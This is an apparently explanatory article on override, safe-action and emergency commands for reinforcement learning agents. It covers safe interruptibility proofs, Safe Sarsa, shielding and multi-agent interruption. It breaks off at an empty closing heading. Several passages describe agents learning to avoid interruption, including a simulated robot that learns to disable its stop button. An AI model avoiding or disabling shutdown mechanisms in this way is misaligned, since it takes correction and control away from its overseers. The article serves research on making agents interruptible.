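# Override, Safe-Action and Emergency Commands for Reinforcement Learning Agents

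## The three kinds of command and how each changes what the agent does

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a warehouse floor, a stretch of airspace, or a video game. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step served the task. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to work that out from the rewards.

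Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, and in the physical world some errors are too damaging to allow. A supervisor may therefore want to intervene after the agent selects an action but before the action takes effect. An override command replaces the agent's action with another. A safe-action command lets the agent choose, but only from a permitted set. An emergency command removes the agent's choice and either stops the agent or runs a fixed routine that brings it to a safe state.

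A command to a learning agent may well change how the agent behaves later, unlike switching off a lawnmower. The agent keeps learning from what happens, even while someone else is controlling it. It could learn to ignore commands, to avoid the situations in which they occur, or to rely on them.

### The reinforcement learning loop

The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now. The agent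 tries to maximise the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An agent learns by improving its policy, and many algorithms do this using Q-values. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines the Q-value of an action in a state as the expected discounted reward from taking that action and following the policy afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy only needs to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

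No agent starts out with accurate Q-values. It estimates them from experience and corrects the estimate a little after each step:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · target

Here α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ in the target they correct towards. With r for the reward and s′ for the next state, Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give update rules that amount to this:

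Q-learning target = r + γ · (the highest Q-value in s′)

Sarsa target = r + γ · (the Q-value in s′ of the action the agent actually takes next)

Suppose the step earned no reward, γ is 0.9, and in the next state the agent values going left at 5 and going right at 2. The agent sometimes picks a random action to explore, and this time it goes right. The Q-learning target is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the Sarsa target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Q-learning estimates the value of always taking the best action, which the agent was not doing, while Sarsa estimates the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its random actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) therefore classifies Q-learning as off-policy and Sarsa as on-policy.

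*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* cites Watkins and Dayan (1992) for the result that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct Q-values, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If a command always blocks an action in a particular state, this condition fails, and the agent never gets the experience it needs to learn that action's value there.

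### Between the chosen action and the executed action

In the plain loop, whatever action the agent selects takes effect. Commands require a command layer between the agent and the environment. This layer receives the chosen action, which the policy selects, and passes the executed action to the environment. The two actions are usually the same.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a very general form of such a layer. Its "protocol program" controls every channel between agent and environment and treats both as black boxes, so it works with any learning algorithm. It can alter the agent's actions and the states and rewards the agent receives. In one example, the agent moves around a grid with lava pits and loses 200 points if it falls into one. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the program sends no action to the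 environment, reports to the agent that it is still on the same square, and gives it a penalty of at least 200 points. The agent stays out of the lava and becomes less likely to try again. But it receives no signal that a person blocked the move, so it can't tell the pit from a wall that carries the same penalty for touching it.

In their plain form, the three commands change only the agent's action and leave the states and rewards as the environment produced them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for safety problems, likewise distinguishes overriding the agent's action from forcing the agent to stay in the same state. The two may be hard for an onlooker to tell apart, but they give the learning algorithm different data, because an override appears as a different action and a forced standstill appears as part of how the environment behaves.

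Commands can come from people or automatic systems. Orseau and Armstrong mention both a signal from an operator's remote control and automatic recognition that a robot is at the edge of a cliff. They say the agent should respond only to channels its designers specify. For drones, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, list a remote pilot, an onboard system that detects and avoids other aircraft, and a runtime-assurance mechanism, which monitors the learned controller and takes over when something looks wrong. They also list malicious interference as a possible source, so attackers could also use a command channel.

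A trained classifier can also decide when to intervene. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) describes a proposal by Hilleli and El-Yaniv that uses interaction with a human to train a classifier to detect unsafe states. When the classifier detects one, a safe policy learned earlier from human demonstrations takes control. In related work by Saunders and colleagues, a person first blocked catastrophic actions by hand, and a model then learned to imitate the person's decisions and replaced them. This worked in simple cases but did not scale to more complex tasks, because the person had to intervene too often.

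*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges, and that the agent be unable to tamper with them. This protects the mechanisms, but an agent could still learn to avoid the places where they become active.

### What each command leaves to the agent

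The commands differ in how much of the agent's choice survives, in how long they last and in what happens afterwards.

| Command | What remains of the agent's choice | How long it lasts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | None; the command specifies the action | One step or several | Handback: the agent's own policy again determines the executed action, and the task goes on |
| Safe-action | A choice within the permitted set | As long as the limit is in force, often the whole run | No handback, since the agent never lost control; lifting the limit restores the full choice |
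| Emergency | None; the system stops or runs a fixed routine | Until the system is at rest or in a safe state | The run ends, or waits for a restart |

An override and an emergency command can produce the same action on any single step. A robot overridden with "stand still" stops moving, just as it would after an emergency stop. During an override, however, the task is still running and the policy will soon resume control, so the agent must cope with whatever position the override leaves it in. An emergency command stops the task, at least for now.

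The set of actions that a safe-action command permits usually depends on the state. A forklift might be allowed its full range of speeds in an empty aisle but only a crawl near people. The agent may have no representation of this set, or it may receive the set as an input and choose from it directly.

### The action-selection function

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, supply a notation that fits all three commands. They extend the Markov decision process with one new part, an action-selection function P_A(a | π, s): the probability that the executed action is a, given the policy π and the state s. The result is a modified-action Markov decision process. They call the agent's own policy the virtual policy, and the behaviour that comes out of P_A the empirical policy. In an ordinary Markov decision process the two coincide:

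P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s)

An override that names an action b moves all the probability to b:

P_A(a | π, s) = 1 if a is b, and 0 otherwise

More generally, the supervisor can supply a whole interruption policy, which the agent must follow while the override is in force. P_A then equals that policy.

For a safe-action command with permitted set C(s), the function deletes the forbidden actions and scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1:

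P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z if a is in C(s), and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to the permitted actions.

An emergency command replaces the policy with the stop routine, from the moment of the command onwards:

P_A(a | π, s) = π_stop(a | s)

Suppose a robot is at a junction and its policy goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.1. The operator can order it to go right, limit it to going right or waiting, or trigger an emergency routine that makes it stand still.

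| | Left | Right | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Override: right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Permitted set: right, wait | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Emergency: stand still | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The permitted actions have a total probability of 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so right gets 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and waiting gets 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Equivalently, the robot can draw actions from its policy until it gets one other than left.

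The override and emergency rows would stay the same whatever the policy was, so the outcome on that step carries no information about whether the robot's preferences were good. Under the safe-action command, the policy still matters. The robot still prefers going right to waiting by three to one, but its preference for left no longer has any effect. A robot that goes left with probability 0.96, right with 0.03 and waits with 0.01 would behave in exactly the same way under this permitted set, and nobody watching the executed actions could tell the two robots apart until the limit was lifted.

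The same permitted set can produce quite different behaviour depending on how the command layer enforces it, and scaling up is only one way to do so. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods that give hard safety guarantees, distinguishes three. Action masking removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses, which gives the formula above for separate actions like those at the junction. Action replacement lets the agent choose freely, then swaps a forbidden choice for a permitted one. If the substitute is random, the 0.6 for left splits evenly, and the robot goes right with probability 0.6 and waits with probability 0.4. If the substitute is a fixed fallback, such as waiting, the robot goes right with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.7. Action projection picks the permitted action closest to the chosen one, so a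 steering angle of 30 degrees becomes 20 under a limit of 20. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and there may be no sensible one for a choice like left, right or wait.

P_A takes the agent's entire policy as input, not just the action the policy selected, so it can describe a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network and lets the agent proceed only if the network passes. Besides commands, Langlois and Everitt use P_A to model faulty motors, exploration noise and physical damage to the agent, all of which make the executed action differ from the chosen one.

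P_A has no memory. It gives the probabilities for one state, whereas an override can last for twenty steps. Conrad and colleagues therefore add a label m that records who is in charge. When m is 0, the policy determines the executed action. When m is 1 or higher, the supervisor with that number does. A starting function gives the probability that an override begins, and a termination function gives the probability that the supervisor hands control back after a certain number of steps. Since m is part of the recorded history, the executed action now depends on history as well as on the present state, and handback occurs at a definite step, when m returns to 0.

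### Which command prevails

Different kinds of command can conflict. Suppose the permitted set at the junction is right and wait, and the operator orders left. The override puts all the probability on left, and the safe-action command then removes left. Z, the total probability of the permitted actions, is now 0, so rescaling them means dividing by zero. The designer has to add a rule to resolve the conflict.

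Krasowski and colleagues define replacement actions as belonging to the set of verified actions, even when they come from human feedback. The safety guarantee depends on this requirement. An action passes verification only if every state it can lead to is safe and offers at least one verified action, so a system that starts in a verified state can continue safely until the end of the run. A single action from outside the set can break this guarantee by leading to a state that offers no verified action.

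The operator can sometimes be right when the permitted set is wrong. This kind of verification never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one, and it depends on a model of the robot and its surroundings that covers everything relevant to safety. If a shelf has collapsed across the right-hand aisle and the model does not include collapsed shelves, the operator is right to order left. The permitted set still seems the better default, because operators also make mistakes and because an attacker who hijacked the command channel could otherwise order any action. A system that needs exceptions can have a separate override, with higher privileges, for the few people entitled to use it.

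Conrad and colleagues include a small version of this arrangement in their simulations. One of their supervisors is hostile and steers the drone away from its goal and towards the nearest other aircraft, but a hard limit prevents it from causing an immediate collision. Their model avoids conflicts between supervisors by using a selection rule to pick one and allowing a new override to begin only when none is active. This is simple, but a collision-avoidance system would have to wait while a pilot holds control. A real aircraft would probably need a ranking of supervisors instead.

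An emergency command should outrank both an override and the agent's own choice, because it exists for cases in which normal operation has failed. How it relates to the permitted set is less clear, because stopping is not always safe. Krasowski and colleagues point out that doing nothing is usually just another action, and it can be a bad one, as when a drone cuts its motors and falls. Designers therefore need to verify the stop routine in advance. One method in their survey keeps a verified routine ready at every moment. At each step, the controller plans a sequence of actions that ends in a region where the system can remain safely for as long as necessary. If it cannot find such a plan at the next step, it carries out the rest of the previous one.

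A workable order of priority is a verified emergency routine first, then the permitted set, then the override, and the agent's policy last.

### Other names for the same mechanisms

The literature has no agreed names for these commands. Perhaps the closest published three-way division is into replacement, projection and masking, but all three are ways of carrying out a safe-action command.

"Interruption" is the broadest of the common terms. Orseau and Armstrong use it to mean that the agent temporarily follows another policy, such as one that makes it step away from a cliff or stop all motion, so the word covers overrides and some stops. "Intervention" is just as loose and usually implies a human. Menkes, Amir and Hallak, in *You just can't go around killing people*, use "take-over" to mean that an operator temporarily terminates the agent's operation and acts in its place. This is an override,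 despite the word "terminate", because the agent later regains control.

Safe-action commands are also called "action pruning" (in Abel and colleagues' work), "masking" and, very often, "shielding". A shield is a program that computes the permitted actions in each state and blocks or replaces the rest. An emergency stop is usually called an "e-stop", but *Mo' States Mo' Problems* (Ainsworth et al., 2019) uses e-stops, which have the form of an emergency command, to speed up learning. They reset the agent during training so that it does not explore parts of the environment that it does not need for the task.

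Documents about oversight tend to classify it by the human's role. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), on run-time robot control, lists five modes of human authority. "Takeover-enabled", where a person assumes direct control, corresponds to an override. "Interrupt-enabled", where a person can pause or stop the robot at any time, is closest to an emergency command, although a short pause followed by a handback is an override with the action "wait". Two other modes require a person's approval before execution, either always or only in high-risk situations, so the person in effect defines a permitted set case by case. "Review-only" is not a command because it takes place after execution.

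*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and recommends graded measures, from throttling to full termination. Throttling is a safe-action command, and redirecting is an override. None of the three kinds of command can reverse what the agent has already done, because they all act before execution.

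### What the agent learns from steps it did not control

Suppose that the robot at the junction chose left, the operator made it go right, and going right earned a reward of 1. The learning algorithm needs a record of this step, and it is not obvious what the record should contain. Krasowski and colleagues list four possibilities:

- the chosen action with the reward received, so that left gets the credit for what right earned
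- the chosen action with the reward minus a penalty for having chosen something forbidden
- the executed action with the reward received, which is what actually happened, but involves an action that the policy did not select
- both of the two preceding records, whenever the agent proposes something forbidden

They expect recording the executed action to suit off-policy learning better, because an off-policy algorithm can learn from behaviour that is not its own, and recording the chosen action to suit on-policy learning. Conrad and colleagues use an on-policy algorithm, but they give the chosen action no credit or blame on steps under an override, because the drone never carried it out. They still use those steps to train the part of the agent that estimates future reward.

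The apparent disagreement between the two groups arises because they have different commands in mind. A shield responds to the agent's choice. If the robot picks left and the shield always substitutes right, the result of going right is a consequence of picking left, so it makes some sense to credit left with it. In the kind of override that Conrad and colleagues study, the situation triggers the command, whatever the policy was about to do. The result would have been the same for any proposed action, so it gives no information about the one the policy proposed. How to record a step therefore depends partly on whether the agent's choice triggered the command.

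How an intervention is recorded can affect both the agent's behavior and its evaluation. In the simplest case, given in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, shutdown means a return of 0. An agent that expects a positive return can then do better by preventing the shutdown, and one that expects a negative return can do better by causing it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that, without separate records, a single human intervention can be counted at once as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence that the robot works autonomously.

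All three commands raise the question of what the agent learns from steps on which it was not in control. The answer depends heavily on the learning algorithm, and so does a command's effect after it has ended. The desirable answer also varies from case to case. If a supervisor overrides a car during training to keep it on the road, but will not be there after deployment, the car should not learn to rely on the supervisor. But a damaged motor also changes the executed action, and Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent should recognise and avoid the possibility of damaging itself. In their notation, an operator who forces the robot to the right and a broken wheel that pulls it to the right can have exactly the same P_A. The designer wants the robot to disregard the operator's command when it learns its task, but to take the broken wheel into account.

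## Override commands: forcing an action while the agent keeps learning its task

Orseau and Armstrong use the example of a warehouse robot to show how a well-meant intervention can distort what a robot learns. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the designers set a reward of 1 for carrying and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing for the trip. Ignoring travel time, a trip outside then earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

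The person wanted to keep the robot dry and didn't mean to make outdoor work less attractive. In the robot's data, however, the rescue looks like part of the task, just as a locked door would. Staying indoors is a fairly harmless response, but a robot could also respond in worse ways, such as blocking its own stop button. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes how this could happen without the robot planning it. The robot sometimes acts at random, and one of these actions happens to cut off access to the button. That trial lasts longer and earns more reward, so the robot repeats the action.

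*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a short post, uses a worked example to show why deleting interrupted episodes from the training data can make things worse. An agent chooses between two actions, a and b. Action b is worth γ/2, while action a leads to a gamble worth γ/3 on average, so b is the better choice. Suppose an operator always interrupts after one particular outcome of the gamble, and the designers delete those episodes. Only the good outcome is left in the data, and the estimate for a rises to 2γ/3. With γ = 0.9, the agent now values a at 0.6 and b at 0.45, so it picks a, the wrong action and the one that leads to more interruptions.

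### Imposing a policy and leaving the observations alone

Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent extra rewards to compensate for what it loses in an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong instead leave the agent's observations and rewards unchanged and temporarily change its behaviour. During an override, the agent follows an interruption policy, and its data look as if it had decided by itself to act that way. In the warehouse, the robot would experience itself turning round and driving inside, instead of being shut down outdoors. It would correctly record that driving inside without a box earns no reward, and nothing in its data would count against fetching boxes.

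Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- I(h), the initiation function, is a number from 0 to 1 that determines whether an interruption should begin after the history h, the sequence of actions and observations so far.
- θ_t is a cap on the probability of an interruption at step t.
- π_INT is the interruption policy, such as "step away from the cliff".

Together they turn any policy π into an interruptible policy:

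INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t · I(h)) · π(a | h)

The agent follows the interruption policy with probability θ_t · I(h) and its own policy otherwise. For example, the robot at the junction, under its own policy, goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.3 and waits with probability 0.1. The operator orders it to go right, so I(h) is 1, and θ_t is 0.9. The robot now goes right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, goes left with probability 0.06 and waits with probability 0.01.

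The robot therefore ignores one order in ten. Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ is the chance that the agent obeys a button press, not the chance that somebody presses the button. The designers set θ, so it is part of the agent, not the environment.

A command that always worked would deprive the agent of experience it needs to learn the task, so Orseau and Armstrong let the agent sometimes disobey. They start θ below 1 and require it to rise towards 1, so that the agent eventually obeys almost always. As θ approaches 1, the command approaches the plain override of the previous section, which puts all the probability on the ordered action.

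### The definition of safe interruptibility

An agent is safely interruptible if, even after many interruptions, it learns to act as though it will never be interrupted again. The definition has to deal with the fact that interruptions change the history the agent learns from and can keep it from exploring enough.

The formal version compares two policies from the same starting point. Write V_t(π → π′) for the expected discounted reward, from step t onwards, of following π′ after a history that π produced. Let π* be the best policy for the task without interruptions. The agent's policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy π_INT, there is a sequence θ_t that rises to 1 and for which

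V_t(INT_θ(π) → π*) − V_t(INT_θ(π) → π) → 0 with probability 1.

Both terms use the agent's actual history before step t, including interruptions, but exclude interruptions from step t on. Their difference therefore measures how much worse the agent's own policy would do than the best one if the commands stopped at step t. It does not count reward lost because of the commands, so a heavily interrupted robot may earn very little and still meet the criterion.

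This is the strong version. The weak version requires only that the average difference over all steps so far goes to 0, so the agent can keep lapsing forever as long as the lapses become rare.

An agent that already follows π* meets the definition immediately. Designers could therefore train a robot without any commands, freeze its policy and add the override afterwards. The definition matters when an agent keeps learning while it works and a supervisor needs to be able to step in.

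Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility covers less than the word "interruptibility" now suggests. It concerns only what the agent learns, so a robot with a flimsy button could satisfy it. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* rules out tampering and makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes safe interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility, the property of an agent that helps its operators to correct or replace it. Safe interruptibility deals with temporary changes to the agent's behaviour, whereas utility indifference, an older idea, deals with changes to its goals.

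### A two-state example of avoidance

Orseau and Armstrong show that not every competent learner would pass, using an environment with two states, s1 and s2, and two actions, a and b. In s1, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in s1, while action a earns 1 and takes it to s2. In s2, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. The operator interrupts only in s2, where the interruption policy forces b. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

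Without interruptions, always taking a is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Always taking b in s1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the best policy is to take a.

With interruptions, an agent in s1 that always chooses a gets less than

1 + 0.5 × (1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − 0.5 × θ

The 1 is the reward for the present step, and 0.5 × (1 − θ) is the discounted expected reward in s2, where the agent earns 1 only if it escapes the interruption. The final 0.5 is the most that all later steps could add. The total is 1.75 at θ = 0.5 and falls as θ rises. Action b still earns exactly 1.8, because an agent that stays in s1 is never interrupted, so b is better whenever θ exceeds 0.4.

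An agent that includes interruptions when it estimates future reward therefore chooses b. If the interruptions stopped, its policy would earn 0.2 less than the best one. This gap never closes, so the agent doesn't meet even the weak definition. The agent has still learned correctly, because it has found the policy that earns the most reward given how the operator behaves, which is what reinforcement learning algorithms are normally designed to do. It has no button to disable, but it avoids the place where commands occur, as the warehouse robot did.

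### Q-learning, Sarsa and a repaired Sarsa

Whether an agent ends up in this position depends on the target it uses to update its Q-values. This section adds Safe Sarsa to the two rules from the previous section. As before, r is the reward and s′ is the next state.

| Algorithm | Target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · (the highest Q-value in s′) |
| Sarsa | r + γ · (the Q-value in s′ of the next executed action) |
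| Safe Sarsa | r + γ · (the Q-value in s′ of an action drawn from the agent's own policy) |

Suppose an agent in the two-state environment has learned the correct values for the task without interruptions. In s2, action a is worth 2, and action b is worth 1, since it earns nothing now and half of 2 later. In s1, action a is worth 2 and action b is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. The agent takes a in s1, earns 1 and arrives in s2, where the operator forces b.

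The Q-learning target for taking a is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The agent's estimate was already 2, so it does not change. The target uses the value of the best action available in s2, even though the operator is about to make the agent take a different one.

Sarsa uses the executed action, b, so its target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. Each interruption pulls the estimate for a down from 2, and when θ is close to 1, the agent is interrupted on nearly every visit to s2. The estimate for a soon drops below that for b, and the agent stops going to s2.

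Orseau and Armstrong introduce Safe Sarsa as a fix. It draws an action from the agent's own policy in s2 and uses that action's Q-value in the target, even though the operator has made the agent execute a different one. The policy nearly always picks a, which gives a target of 2. If the agent still explores 10% of the time, it picks b in 5% of the draws, and the target averages 1.975. This small shortfall comes from the agent's own exploration and disappears as exploration fades.

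Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe Sarsa meet the strong definition, under conditions on exploration, and that ordinary Sarsa fails even the weak one. They attribute the difference to off-policy versus on-policy learning, an explanation that Langlois and Everitt later corrected.

On the interrupted step, the agent also learns that action b earns 0 in s2. This is true, and so does no harm, as long as the agent records the action it executed. If it recorded the action it chose, it would conclude that a had earned 0 in s2, and even Q-learning would go wrong. *AI Safety Gridworlds* reports this problem with Rainbow, an agent that combines Q-learning with neural networks. In the paper's test, the agent has to pass through a corridor where it faces a 50% chance of an interruption, and it can take a longer path over a button that switches the interruptions off. Rainbow learned to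 ignore the interruptions only after a small change to the code made it update on the executed action instead of the one it had proposed. The paper also restricts Rainbow to one-step targets like those in the table, because targets that add up rewards over several steps depend partly on the actions the agent actually took, so interruptions would again affect what it learns.

An experiment by Riedl and Harrison looks at first like a counterexample. Their simulated robot, a Q-learner on a small grid, earned 10 points for each step in a work cell and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed a button that moved the robot away from the work cell in a random direction by remote control. The robot trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each. Without interruptions, it earned 9,967 points per trial. When interruptions began only after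 training, it never touched the button and earned 5,655. When they occurred during training, it learned to walk to the button, disable it and then go to work, and earned 9,945.

The result probably does not contradict the theorem. The proof applies to commands that replace the agent's action and are recorded in its data as its own action. In Riedl and Harrison's experiment, remote control seems instead to have appeared to the robot as an event in its environment that made it lose its place whenever the person reached the button. This is the same problem as in the robot-in-the-rain example, and Q-learning does not protect against it. The guarantee requires both a suitable algorithm and a log that records the forced action as the agent's own.

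### Obeying more and more while still exploring

The proofs assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, as Q-learning usually requires. They also assume that there are finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that rewards are bounded and that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. The agent's policy must also become greedy, so that in the end it always picks the action with the highest Q-value.

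These requirements pull in different directions. The agent must explore forever, but less and less. It must also obey more and more, and every obeyed command is a lost opportunity to explore. Orseau and Armstrong show that all of this is possible if both changes are slow enough. Let ε be the probability that the agent picks a random action when it is free to choose, and let n be the number of times it has visited the current state. One schedule that works is

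ε = c / √n and θ = 1 − c′ / √n

where c and c′ are constants greater than 0 and at most 1. Even if the operator gives a command on every visit, the agent is free with probability at least c′/√n, and when free it explores with probability c/√n. Both happen together with probability at least cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent explores the state infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ each shrank like 1/n instead, the chance would shrink like 1/n², and the agent could expect fewer than two free explorations of that state however long it ran.

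If c and c′ are both 1 and the operator gives a command on every visit to a certain state, the agent obeys with probability 0.9 on the hundredth visit and 0.99 on the ten-thousandth. Over those 10,000 visits it ignores about 200 commands, and it explores on only about ten of those occasions. That many ignored commands would be acceptable if the command saves a robot from getting wet, but not if it keeps the robot from hitting somebody.

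Orseau and Armstrong also give a schedule that depends on the total number of steps t instead of visits to each state, with ε = c / log t and θ = 1 − c′ / log t. This schedule is far slower; with c′ = 1, θ is about 0.93 after a million steps and takes around 10⁴³ steps to reach 0.99.

They leave open whether θ can rise faster without losing the guarantee. Their argument about visits gives part of the answer, because it uses only the product of ε and 1 − θ. A designer could let 1 − θ shrink as n to the power −0.9 and ε as n to the power −0.1. The agent would then ignore only about 16 of the 10,000 commands. But on its ten-thousandth visit, it would still have about a 40% chance of acting at random when free to choose, so it would do its job worse.

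Riedl and Harrison object that designers have to find the right schedule by experiment. The existing formulas leave the constants open and don't specify how soon the agent becomes competent, so in practice the objection largely stands. The objection is weaker when commands are rare. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use similar schedules, which they note are designed for the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step. If the operator intervenes on only half of the visits to each state, the agent can explore on the other half and could obey every command from the start.

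### An ideal agent in any computable environment

Q-learning and Sarsa need a small, well-behaved environment. Some writers on AI risk have argued that a much more intelligent agent would resist being switched off because that would lower its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong investigated whether this must be so by studying an idealised agent that no computer could run.

The best-known such agent is AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, weighs them by a prior, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and plans for the highest expected reward. But AIXI may stop exploring too early and never come to act optimally, so it does not suit a definition that requires the agent to approach the optimum. The agent used instead comes from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). It goes through a fixed list of all deterministic computable environments,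 finds the first that fits all its observations, and follows the best policy for that one. It also has phases of random action, in case the environment it has selected is the wrong one. In the original version, a phase starts at step t with probability 1/t and lasts log t steps.

At this rate of exploration, θ would have to follow 1 − 1/log(log t), which is only about 0.62 after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong instead let the agent start exploring with probability roughly 1/√t, so that θ can follow 1 − 1/log(t + 1), which is about 0.93 at that point.

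They then prove that the agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense in every deterministic computable environment. The agent never rejects the true environment, because no observation can contradict it. It therefore moves down its list only a finite number of times and then stays with one candidate. If that candidate is wrong in a way that keeps reducing the agent's reward, some fixed sequence of actions would expose the error. To carry it out, the agent must begin an exploration phase, choose that sequence by chance and complete it without being interrupted. This is very unlikely at any particular moment, but the probabilities add up to infinity over time, so the agent eventually completes the sequence and drops the candidate.

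*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* also proves that, for all reasonable ways of discounting, no agent is optimal in the strong sense across all these environments, so the weak sense is the most one can ask for. It further proves that no computable agent is optimal in either sense. Orseau and Armstrong's proof therefore shows that an agent can be highly capable without resisting interruption, but it tells a designer little about whether a particular powerful system, trained in some other way, will resist.

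### Several learners at once

Commands given to one learner can also affect another. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, which earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the first car, often takes over to brake, which slows both cars down. Bob, in the second, never intervenes. Adam doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to drive too close, because the penalty for this is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. If snow appears on the road and Adam needs to slow down, he can no longer do so safely.

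Nobody overrode Bob's car, so giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm doesn't solve the problem. Orseau and Armstrong's definition also doesn't fit this case well, because it compares the agent with an optimal policy. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and many algorithms never converge to an optimum.

El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define dynamic safe interruptibility, which concerns the learning process and not its result. Let Q_t stand for the Q-values of all the agents at step t. The definition has two conditions:

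- Some sequence θ_t rises to 1 and still lets the agents try every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each agent i, P(next Q-values of i | Q_t, state, action, θ) = P(next Q-values of i | Q_t, state, action).

Under the second condition, interruptions may change which steps occur, but their strength does not affect what an agent learns from a step, given the state, the action and the current Q-values.

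How easily a system meets this condition depends on what the agents can observe. A joint-action learner observes what every agent did and keeps a Q-value for each combination of actions. Given that combination, the reward and the next state do not depend on why each agent acted as it did. If Bob's car records "Adam's car braked and I kept my speed", it makes no difference whether Adam or the software braked. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that joint-action learners are dynamically safely interruptible if they explore sufficiently and their update rule is neutral, which means that neither the rule nor the data it uses depends on θ except through the combination of actions just taken. Q-learning and the repaired version of Sarsa are neutral, but the original Sarsa is not, because its data include the next executed action.

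Storing a value for every combination of actions takes a lot of memory. With ten agents and five actions each, every state has almost ten million combinations. Most practical systems instead use independent learners, which record only their own action, and for these the guarantee fails even in a simple game. Two agents each pick 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their picks match and 0 otherwise. The operator always tries to force the first agent to play 0 and the second to play 1. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1. When the first agent plays 0, it earns the reward only if the second is not interrupted and picks 0 while exploring, which has probability (ε/2) × (1 − θ). With ε = 0.2, this is 0.1 without interruptions and 0.01 at θ = 0.9. The first agent's observations show that playing 0 has become ten times less likely to earn the reward, but not that the operator caused the change.

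El Mhamdi and colleagues propose telling every agent, at the end of each step, whether any agent was under an override, and having all agents discard the steps where one was. They prove that the remaining steps have the same statistics as a system without interruptions. Independent learners with a neutral rule and enough exploration then meet the definition.

Discarding data caused the problem in the gamble example, where the designers deleted an entire episode because of how it turned out, which removed bad luck from the record. El Mhamdi and colleagues also discard data, but only the individual steps that were interrupted. Whether a step is interrupted is decided before its outcome, so good and bad outcomes are deleted in proportion. In the gamble, their method would remove only the step on which the operator intervened and would keep the unlucky step that led to it.

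This leaves the agents with less data to learn from. If operators try to interrupt everyone at every step and θ is 0.9, two cars can use only 1% of their steps, and five cars only 0.001%. El Mhamdi and colleagues also point out two gaps in the guarantee. Interruptions push the agents towards some states more than others, which can change the pattern of behaviour they settle into if several are stable. And if agents predict each other's strategies, interruptions influence them again through those predictions.

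### What the guarantees assume

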